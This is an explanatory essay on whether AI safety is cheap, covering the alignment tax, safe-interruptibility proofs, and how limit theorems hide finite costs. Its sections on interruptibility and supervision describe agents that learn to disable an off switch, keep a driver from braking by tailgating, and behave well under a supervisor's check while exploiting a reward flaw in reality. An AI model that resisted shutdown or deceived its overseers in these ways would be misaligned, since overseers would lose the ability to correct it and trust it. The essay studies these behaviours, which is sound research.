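# Is AI Safety Cheap? Convergence Guarantees, Equal Benchmark Scores and Measured Costs

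## What does it mean to say that AI safety is cheap?

Saying that AI safety is cheap means that the alignment tax, or safety tax, is small. This tax is the disadvantage of a safe AI system compared with a similar system without the safety measure, such as lost ability, extra computing power, extra staff time or a later release. The term grew from a sense of "aligned" in which an AI system tries to do what its operators want.

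Two quite different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim that AI safety is cheap. One is a mathematical proof that a learning system under a safety restriction eventually performs as well as an unrestricted one. The other is a table of test results in which a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, scores about as well with safety training as without it.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

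The term "alignment tax" spread through "Current work in AI alignment", a talk the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave at a 2019 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The talk was published in April 2020. Wiktionary lists it as the first recorded use of the term and says Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. The tax is the gap between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

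The alignment tax includes only some of the expenses of building a good system. The overview slide from Christiano's talk, posted in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divides the job of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, pointed out that the tax, which Shah describes as the extra technical cost of safety, applies only to alignment. Money spent on reducing a translation model's errors improves its competence, and a developer would spend it anyway.

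The encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* summarizes Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get companies to accept it, either by persuading a single company or by arranging for a group of companies to accept it together. The other is for researchers to reduce it, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. Evidence that the tax is small matters to both efforts, since companies need less persuasion to accept a small tax and researchers have less of it to remove.

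If the tax is zero, the safe system does everything the unsafe one does at the same price, so a developer has no reason to release the unsafe one. The tax is prohibitive when safety removes everything that made the system useful, leaving only a choice between an unsafe system and none. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, though some people expect the tax to fall below zero, so that safety work makes a system more useful than it would otherwise have been.

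### Leike's three taxes

"Cost" is still too vague to measure. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* splits it into three kinds, drawing on OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. While training the first InstructGPT, OpenAI saw scores drop on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in reversed most, but not all, of the drop. Leike prefers to express such a loss as the extra computation needed to restore the original performance, which is close to a monetary cost.

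A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3 to develop. Most of that cost does not grow with the size of the model, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a smaller percentage of the model's development cost.

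A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into a version aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, reusable code and data had cut it to about three. Leike did not expect it to stay that short, because developers need new training methods and infrastructure once models do work that people struggle to check.

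These figures come from the years of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, so they don't reflect what a developer spends in 2026. But the division is still useful, mainly because it shows how much a single test score leaves out.

Leike is concerned about this because companies compete. Suppose several companies start with equally capable models, and one makes its model safer but worse at translation. Customers who need translation have a reason to leave for a rival, and because switching providers is easy, Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Unless somebody enforces a common standard, companies in a fiercely competitive market cannot sustain a significant tax. Leike's example is suggestive at best. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and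 were more widely adopted. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

The tolerable tax can be very large for AI systems that don't compete in a market. Leike considers systems that do alignment research for their own developer and so have no customers to lose. If that research would cost 1% of the next model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax brings it to 11%, which a developer might well accept. The same percentage can be ruinous for a product but acceptable for a research tool, so whether safety is cheap depends on who is paying and what for.

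### How an agent learns from reward

The theorems mostly concern reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

A courier robot carries parcels from a loading dock to an office. It can take a corridor, which always works and earns 6 points, or cross a yard to a door that is open on 80% of runs. If the door is open, the robot delivers the parcel fast and earns 10 points. If it is locked, the robot can't deliver the parcel and earns nothing. Crossing the yard is the better route because it earns 8 points a run on average, but the robot starts without the 80% figure and can learn it only by trying the door.

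Researchers write such a task down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on interrupting learning agents, an MDP is a list of five things, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$, the states: at the dock, in the corridor, at the yard door, at the office.
- $A$, the actions: take the corridor, cross the yard.
- $T$, the chances of moving from one state to another, such as the 80%.
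- $R$, the rewards.
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

"Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. In this example, the best policy is "always cross the yard".

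An agent also loses reward and uses up trials while it learns the best policy, and there is a common measure for each. Regret is the total reward the agent loses during learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. If the robot alternates between the two routes for 100 runs and then settles on the yard, it loses an average of 2 points on each of its 50 corridor runs, so its expected regret reaches 100 points and stays there. Sample complexity is the number of trials an agent needs to come within a stated distance of the best policy. For this robot it is 100 runs, ignoring the small chance that 50 crossings give a misleading estimate of how the door behaves.

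If we add a safety rule because forklifts use the yard, a member of staff must escort the robot until it has made 50 crossings. Staff can escort only one run in ten, so the robot needs 500 runs to make the same 50 crossings. It spends the other 450 runs in the corridor, at an expected regret of 900 points. From run 501 onwards, it behaves identically to the unescorted robot.

### The two arguments

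With that vocabulary the argument from theorems goes like this:

1. In the limit, a safe learner performs as well as an unconstrained learner.
2. If the two have the same limit, safety costs little. *(Needs further support.)*
3. If safety costs little, a developer loses little by adopting it. *(Needs further support.)*
4. So a developer loses little by adopting the safe learner.

The argument from tests has a similar shape:

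1. A safety-trained model scores about the same on standard tests as its comparison model.
2. If the scores are the same, the model has lost nothing. *(Needs further support.)*
3. If the model has lost nothing, safety costs little. *(Needs further support.)*
4. So safety costs little.

Hardly anyone endorses the whole argument from theorems. The people who prove such results tend to stop at its first premise, which contains the mathematics. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines what it takes for an agent not to learn to prevent or seek interruption by a human operator, and proves that some standard learning algorithms already qualify or "can easily be made so". "Easily" describes the change to the algorithm, not what that change would cost a company. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves that an agent which sometimes hands control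 to a trusted mentor has sublinear regret against the best of its mentors. This means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. That is again a bound on reward. The steps from "same limit" to "low cost", and from there to "a developer loses little", are the reader's inferences.

The courier robot shows why the inference needs further support. After $T$ runs, with $T$ at least 500, the average loss per run is $100/T$ points for the free robot and $900/T$ for the escorted one. Both averages go to zero as $T$ grows, so their limits are equal, but the escorted robot still loses nine times as much. Whether 900 points is a lot depends on how many runs the owner will need. The regret also leaves out the escorts' wages, because the reward doesn't include them.

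The argument from tests has more open defenders. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to the data on which a language model first trains. It reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities", expresses optimism that minor adjustments could deal with it, and holds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when its safety tax is low. The paper thus covers both the test result and a link to adoption, but a marginal effect is not quite the same as none, and saying that developers are more likely to adopt a technique is weaker than saying that they lose little by doing so. To its credit, the paper counts the difficulty of implementing a method as part of the tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. It opens with a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment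 researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The survey is evidence about what researchers believe, but it does not measure a cost, and two goals can be compatible even if pursuing one makes the other harder to achieve.

Equal scores leave two gaps. Tests cover what their designers thought to include, and a model can keep its marks on a science exam while turning away customers with legitimate requests, a loss that Leike lists as a possible performance tax in its own right. The larger gap, to my mind the one that readers of such tables most often miss,

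 is that a test score registers only the performance tax. A model that matched its rival on every question could still have taken an extra six months and a large team to produce.

### Cheap compared with what?

A tax is a difference between two systems, so a figure for it means little until somebody names the second system. Researchers do not all name the same one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the pretrained model and defines

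$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the same model after safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) works backwards from the finished product. The researchers take a released model with its safety training in place and edit its internal weights to cancel a single direction associated with refusing requests. The edited copy, which no longer has that defence, serves as the unaligned counterpart.

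The choice of baseline can change even the sign of the tax. Suppose that on some test a pretrained model scores 60, a version with instruction training but no safety training scores 72, the finished safe model scores 70, and a copy of it with the refusals edited out scores 71. The tax is −10 (a benefit) against the pretrained model, 2 against the instruction-trained version, and 1 against the edited copy. A developer deciding whether to add safety training to a product wants the comparison with the instruction-trained version, which is the only one of the three that requires a second training run.

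The other two baselines are easier to obtain, but each can make the safe model look better than it should. A pretrained model is a weak baseline because it has not been trained to be helpful. Leike reports that people comparing answers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That is a large negative tax, but most of it probably reflects the value of following instructions. The edited copy keeps most of the model's abilities but not all of them, and any damage from the edit lowers the comparison score and makes the tax look smaller. Removing refusals also would not restore a skill that safety training had eroded in some other way.

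Theorems also use a comparison system, which for Ebtekar and Cohen is the best mentor rather than the best possible policy. If the courier robot's only mentor always takes the corridor, the robot could earn 6 points a run forever and satisfy the guarantee, because it has no regret against the mentor, even though it earns 2 points a run less than it would by crossing the yard. Ebtekar and Cohen have a good reason for setting the lower standard, because in a fully general environment, an agent that is certain to find the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including irreversible ones. They also doubt that the best policy is desirable, since an agent that perfectly maximizes its formal reward may act against what its designers intended.

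## What has been proved about safe agents in the long run?

Orseau and Armstrong proved the best-known guarantee for safe agents, which concerns the stop button. A learning agent that loses reward whenever somebody stops it has a reason to keep away from the button. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats this problem as one part of corrigibility, the wider aim of building agents that let their makers correct them.

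Orseau and Armstrong open with a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a member of staff shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot treats these shutdowns as part of what happens outdoors, so they lower its average return from going outside. The staff meant only to get the robot out of the rain, but they have taught it to prefer sorting, the less important job.

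Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward and ask only whether interruptions distort what the agent learns from it.

### Interruption as a change of policy

Trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted runs from the robot's experience can introduce a new bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. The same can happen with the courier robot. Suppose staff stop it whenever it finds the yard door locked. If we delete those runs, only the runs with an open door remain, and crossing the yard looks worth 10 points when it is worth 8. If the corridor were worth 9, the robot would wrongly choose the yard.

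Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own policy. Their scheme has three parts. $I(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the history $h$ so far calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a signal. $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over, such as "stop moving". $\theta_t$ is an upper limit on the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$. The interruption operator combines them with the agent's base policy $\pi$:

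$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

The agent follows the interruption policy with probability $\theta_t I(h)$ and its own policy otherwise. Here $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not how often people press it. At $\theta_t = 0.9$, the agent ignores one press in ten. This is an odd feature for a safety device, and it is there because of how the agent explores.

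The theorems apply to agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. They aren't needed for an agent that has finished learning, because its designer can train it without interruptions, freeze the policy and then add a button that always works.

### Two standards of eventual success

To state what such an agent should achieve, Orseau and Armstrong borrow two definitions from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Take the history that the agent has actually produced by step $t$. Let $V^\pi_t$ be the discounted reward it can expect from there if it continues with its own policy, and $V^*_t$ the reward it could expect from the same point under the best possible policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between them closes:

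$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_t - V^\pi_t\right] = 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap closes only on average:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_k - V^\pi_k\right] = 0$$

The weak version allows an agent to make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a share of its time that shrinks toward zero. For example, an agent that blunders at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 blunders in its first million steps, which is 0.1% of the total, and that share keeps falling. Both versions compare the agent with the best it could still do from its current situation, so even an agent that has permanently ruined its prospects can count as optimal.

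A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some schedule of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which the gap between the base policy and the best policy vanishes, either strongly or weakly. The gap is measured from each point in the history that the interrupted agent produces, with both policies running without interruptions from then on. People can interrupt such an agent repeatedly, and it will still come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

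### An agent that learns to avoid the button

A two-state example in the paper shows how an agent can fail the test. The agent starts in state 1. Action $b$ keeps it there and earns 0.9. Action $a$ earns 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, $a$ earns another 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ and always choosing $b$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$, so $a$ is better.

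Now suppose interruptions succeed in state 2 with probability $\theta$. The first step still earns 1. The second earns $1-\theta$ on average, which the discount halves. From the third step on the agent can't earn more than 1 a step, and after discounting those steps add at most 0.5. Choosing $a$ is therefore worth less than

$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + 0.5,$$

which is 1.75 at $\theta = 0.5$ and lower still for a more reliable button. Choosing $b$ is still worth 1.8, because the agent never enters the state where people interrupt it. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will learn to stay in state 1. It is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense, because without interruptions its policy is worth 1.8 at every step, forever 0.2 short of the best.

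The safe agent keeps choosing $a$ and keeps getting interrupted. If the button always works, the formula caps the safe agent's value at 1.5, while the evasive agent gets 1.8. The safe agent therefore loses at least a sixth of the reward the evasive agent gets, and this loss doesn't shrink over time. The theorem doesn't count the loss because it compares policies in a world without interruptions. Anyone who cites the result as evidence that safe agents lose no reward in the long run needs to specify whether they mean a world with interruptions or one without.

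### Q-learning, Sarsa and a one-line repair

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much each action seems to be worth in each state. After every step, they move one entry of the table towards a target made up of the reward $r$ just received and an estimate of what the next state $s'$ is worth. They differ only in that estimate:

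- Q-learning uses $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the value of the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{t+1})$, the value of the action that the agent really takes next.

Suppose the agent takes $a$ in state 1 and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take $b$. Q-learning updates its estimate for $a$ in state 1 using the value of the best action in state 2, whatever the agent does there. The forced move changes only the table entry for $b$ in state 2, which is accurate because $b$ earns 0. Sarsa instead updates its estimate for $a$ using the value of $b$, the action the agent took. After enough interruptions, that estimate falls below 1.8 and the agent stops going to state 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

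The repair changes one term. Safe Sarsa, as they call it, uses

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

where $a'$ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent gets to carry it out. This is enough to give Sarsa the strong guarantee. In computation the change costs next to nothing, since it takes one extra draw from a policy that the agent already has.

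### How often the button may fail

These proofs hold only if the task has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other. Rewards must be bounded, and the size of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, even as the share of moves it picks at random falls to zero.

The need for endless exploration is why the button can't be perfect. If it always worked in some state, the agent would only ever take the forced action there and would learn nothing about the others. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that leave enough room. One is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $t$ counts all the steps so far. The other is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts visits to the present state. The constant $c$ can be any positive number up to 1. With $c = 1$ the button fails this often:

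| Steps $t$, or visits $n$ | Failures under $1 - 1/\log t$ | Failures under $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 0.1% |

Under the first schedule, failures don't fall to 1% until around step $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, which would take about $10^{27}$ years at a billion steps a second. Under the second schedule, failures in each state fall to 1% after the robot has visited that state 10,000 times. The button doesn't work at all on the first visit to a state, and emergencies are probably most likely in states the robot has rarely visited.

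A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows down learning. With $c = 0.01$, the second schedule gives a button that works 99% of the time from the first visit. But if the operator presses it on every visit to a state with four actions, the agent can try an action that neither policy favours only when the button fails while the agent is exploring. Under the paper's fastest exploration setting for this schedule, the chance of this on visit $n$ is $c/(4n)$. Over 10,000 visits, that gives an average of about 2.4 tries with $c = 1$ and 0.024 with $c = 0.01$. The proof holds for both values because the sum of $1/n$ grows without limit, though very slowly.

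This is the worst case. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) call the convergence under their own version of these schedules "really slow", but point out that the schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. They expect faster schedules to be enough in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the button can become reliable sooner without losing the guarantee.

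These schedules do not meet current guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. A developer can build a button that always works, but the proof no longer applies if the operator uses it heavily in some state while the agent is still learning.

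### An ideal agent for every computable world

Few real environments are finite and allow recovery from mistakes, so Orseau and Armstrong also consider a much larger class, consisting of every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. They adapt an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter, which works through a fixed list of possible environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. It occasionally takes a burst of random actions, in case a later environment on the list is the true one.

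In the original design, a burst begins at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. That leaves so little exploration that the button would have to follow the schedule $1 - 1/\log\log t$, and it would still fail 38% of the time at step one million. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability of a burst to roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$, which brings the schedule back to about $1 - 1/\log t$, and prove that, with this change, the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

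No computer could run this agent. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that in this class of environments no deterministic policy is strongly optimal, and any weakly optimal one is uncomputable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves strong optimality for an agent that explores at random and looks only a bounded distance ahead, but the result doesn't cover interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong use the universal agent to make a philosophical point. They offer it as a counterexample to some writers' argument that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

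### Several learners on one road

The guarantee can fail when agents learn alongside one another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars earn reward for reaching their destination quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes interrupts his car by taking the wheel and braking, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind. So Bob's car learns to tailgate, which leaves Adam afraid to interrupt. This can happen even if each car runs an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own, because Bob's car learns from the interruptions to Adam's.

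With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so instead of optimality the researchers require that exploration can continue forever and that interruptions don't change what an agent learns from a given state and set of actions. Q-learning agents that see everyone's actions meet both requirements. Agents that see only their own actions don't, unless a signal tells them when any agent has been interrupted and they discard those steps. Discarding data is harmless in this model because the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on how the step turns out. In the courier example, interruptions did depend on the outcome, since staff stepped in only after the robot had found the door locked.

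This result is weaker evidence than the single-agent one that agents can be made safe with little loss of performance. It shows that the learning process is protected from interruptions, but not that the agents end up performing well.

### What happened in tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Its path crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can take a slightly longer route to step on a button that disables the interruptions.

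A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to use the button. Like Sarsa, it learns the value of the policy it is following. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions as the theory predicts, but only after the researchers made a small change to their code. When an interruption overrode Rainbow's choice, the program had to learn from the action carried out rather than the one Rainbow had proposed. The problem takes little work to fix once somebody has noticed it, but a developer who simply picked an algorithm with a proof behind it could easily miss it.

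A2C is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. This is a large gap because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models with reinforcement learning.

Möhn ran Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa, on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart moved too far right. The cart's average position shifted left under both algorithms, from −0.06 to −0.12 for Sarsa(λ) and from −0.07 to −0.16 for Q-learning. These shifts are little evidence for or against the theorem, though they appear to count against it, because the experiment ended the episode at each interruption and didn't use the paper's scheme. Möhn was left with "more questions than answers".

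### Is off-policy learning the explanation?

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) find that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit. Their analysis disproves the rule, suggested by both the proofs and the gridworld tests, that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy algorithms learn to avoid them.

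Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm with the same update as Safe Sarsa, both ignore interruptions because they estimate future reward as if the agent will always carry out its own choices. Ordinary Sarsa, also called Empirical Sarsa, uses the actions actually carried out, so it avoids states where interruptions would reduce its reward. Evolution strategies keep whichever policies get the most total reward, so they adapt to interruptions in any way that increases that total.

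Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on the off-switch task and on a second task with a bottle of whisky in the agent's path. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. In a third task, the agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one at random. In either place it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy does in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. The last column gives the average reward, calculated from these rewards and the policies that the algorithms learned.

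| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Average reward under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | 2.7 |

The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore every change to their actions, including damage they do to themselves. A designer can sometimes avoid this by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the interruption as outside it, but that works only for simple kinds of interference.

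The supervisor task is the clearest case in which safer learners still earn less reward in the limit. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to exploiting the flaw in reality, which would be optimal only without a supervisor, and the supervisor catches them nearly every time. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. Evolution strategies find the highest-scoring policy, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the low scorers arguably preferable, because they make the reward flaw obvious to the supervisor. That seems right, but these safer learners earn 5.3 points less per episode than the deceptive policy.

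### After the interruption

The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, so it needs no memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's model to simulated drones that see only part of the traffic around them and must rely on memory. The drones flew each mission twice in the same conditions, once with a temporary override and once without.

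With a standard policy, in about 15% of pairs the overridden drone collided after it got control back, while its undisturbed twin did not. Longer overrides did more harm. In one test, a single override of 20 steps turned success into failure in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four overrides of 5 steps each. During an override, the drone's memory records the results of manoeuvres it didn't choose, which then affect how it flies. Wiping the memory at handback made collisions more common because the drone also lost useful information. Three redesigned networks that take in information about the override reduced the 15% figure to 4–6%, and they flew undisturbed missions about as well as the standard policy or better.

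## Does reaching the same limit mean that the cost is small?

No, a safe learner can reach the same limit as an unrestricted one but take far longer, permanently damage itself on the way, or get there too late to be useful. A limit theorem without a rate doesn't rule out a long delay, and many such theorems don't count permanent damage as a loss.

### Ten times the constant, a hundred times the data

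Suppose that after $T$ steps a learner's average loss per step is $C/\sqrt{T}$, where $C$ is some constant. Its total regret is then $C\sqrt{T}$, which theorists usually shorten to $O(\sqrt{T})$, meaning "at most some constant times $\sqrt{T}$ once $T$ is large". The shorthand leaves out $C$. To bring the average loss down to a target $a$, the learner needs

$$T = \left(\frac{C}{a}\right)^2$$

steps. If the target is 0.01, a learner with $C = 1$ gets there in 10,000 steps and a learner with $C = 10$ in 1,000,000. Both have $O(\sqrt{T})$ regret and both lose nothing in the limit, but the second needs a hundred times the data. That may hardly matter if the steps are moves in a simulated game. It matters a great deal if they are surgical operations. A slower rate can do even more damage than a larger constant: if the average loss falls as $1/T^{1/4}$, then even with a constant of 1 the same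 target takes 100 million steps.

Many limit theorems give no rate of convergence. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that repeatedly picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, favouring the more credible ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy goes to zero in a very broad class of environments, but their assumptions about those environments are too weak to give a rate.

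One of their examples shows how little we can learn from the limit about a finite stretch of time. In a row of slot machines, one reliably pays $1-\varepsilon$. Of the $n$ others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and the agent doesn't know which one pays. Thompson sampling ignores the reliable machine, because that machine isn't the best choice under any hypothesis, and tries about $n/2$ of the others before it finds the winner. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it loses about 500 points during the search. An agent that stays with the reliable machine never reaches the optimum, but it loses only 0.001 points a pull. It would take 500,000 pulls to lose 500 points, and until then it is usually ahead of Thompson sampling.

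Convergence can be slower still. Ebtekar and Cohen cite an earlier result about agents that consider every computable environment. Even if such an agent never sees a negative reward, its confidence that it never will can grow more slowly than any computable function, so no program could calculate in general how long the agent will take to reach a given level of confidence.

### Why the agent must try everything

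Orseau and Armstrong's results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They prove that if an agent has the strong guarantee, meaning that its policy approaches the best available one in every computable environment, then with probability 1 it is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

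The theorem requires that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. This one condition, called the No Heaven assumption, still allows occasional perfect scores.

Suppose the courier robot has driven down the loading ramp at full speed a hundred times and gained nothing. A computer could simulate a world that matches the real one up to this point, but in which the 101st attempt brings maximal reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too. If the robot never tries again, it will fall short of the best policy there, and the guarantee will be false. After the 101st attempt, the same argument applies to the 102nd. The robot must therefore repeat every computable behaviour infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. The No Heaven assumption matters because a robot that already had near-maximal reward forever would have nothing to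 gain from another attempt.

If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is less than 1 in 20,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The robot can avoid destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the robot never again meets a recognizable situation in which it could destroy itself with at least some small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, they concede, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its powers before destruction became inaccessible. For the weaker guarantee, where the gap closes only on average, they prove the slightly weaker result that either the agent is destroyed or its destruction stops being regularly accessible.

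This theorem depends on a very strong guarantee, that the agent will approach the best policy even if the ramp leads to paradise. A designer who rules out that possibility can let the robot stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that does stop. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value per step from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, another is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. It may miss a large reward, so it has no guarantee of approaching the best policy, but its behaviour is sensible. Here the guarantee would make the agent dangerous, and very little is lost without it.

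### Optimal at the bottom of a drain

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current situation. A robot that has fallen into an open drain therefore counts as optimal if no policy can earn any reward there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, warns that this standard gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them, in case one contains a large reward.

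Regret against the best policy from the start does count the fall, because the robot loses 8 points on every later run. The total loss can then grow in proportion to time, so the reassuring theorem no longer holds. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues restore it by assuming that an agent can always recover most of its losses by switching to the best policy, however badly it has behaved before. They prove that under this assumption, and some conditions on discounting, an agent whose expected shortfall vanishes also has sublinear regret. The assumption is reasonable for a simulated warehouse that can be restarted, but for a physical robot it rules out the accidents that safety measures are meant to prevent.

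### The owner's deadline

Even a learner that converges at a known speed and never has an accident may converge too late. The escorted courier robot needed 500 runs to learn what the free robot learned in 100. What this costs the owner depends on how long the robot stays in service:

| Runs in service | Free robot earns | Escorted robot earns | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3,100 | 2,480 | 20% |
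| 5,000 | 39,900 | 39,100 | 2% |
| 50,000 | 399,900 | 399,100 | 0.2% |

A limit theorem describes the robot's performance beyond the last row of the table. If the owner replaces the robot after 400 runs, the escorted robot never finishes learning, and the owner earns nothing from the excellent performance it would have had from run 501 onwards. A late release would shorten its useful life further.

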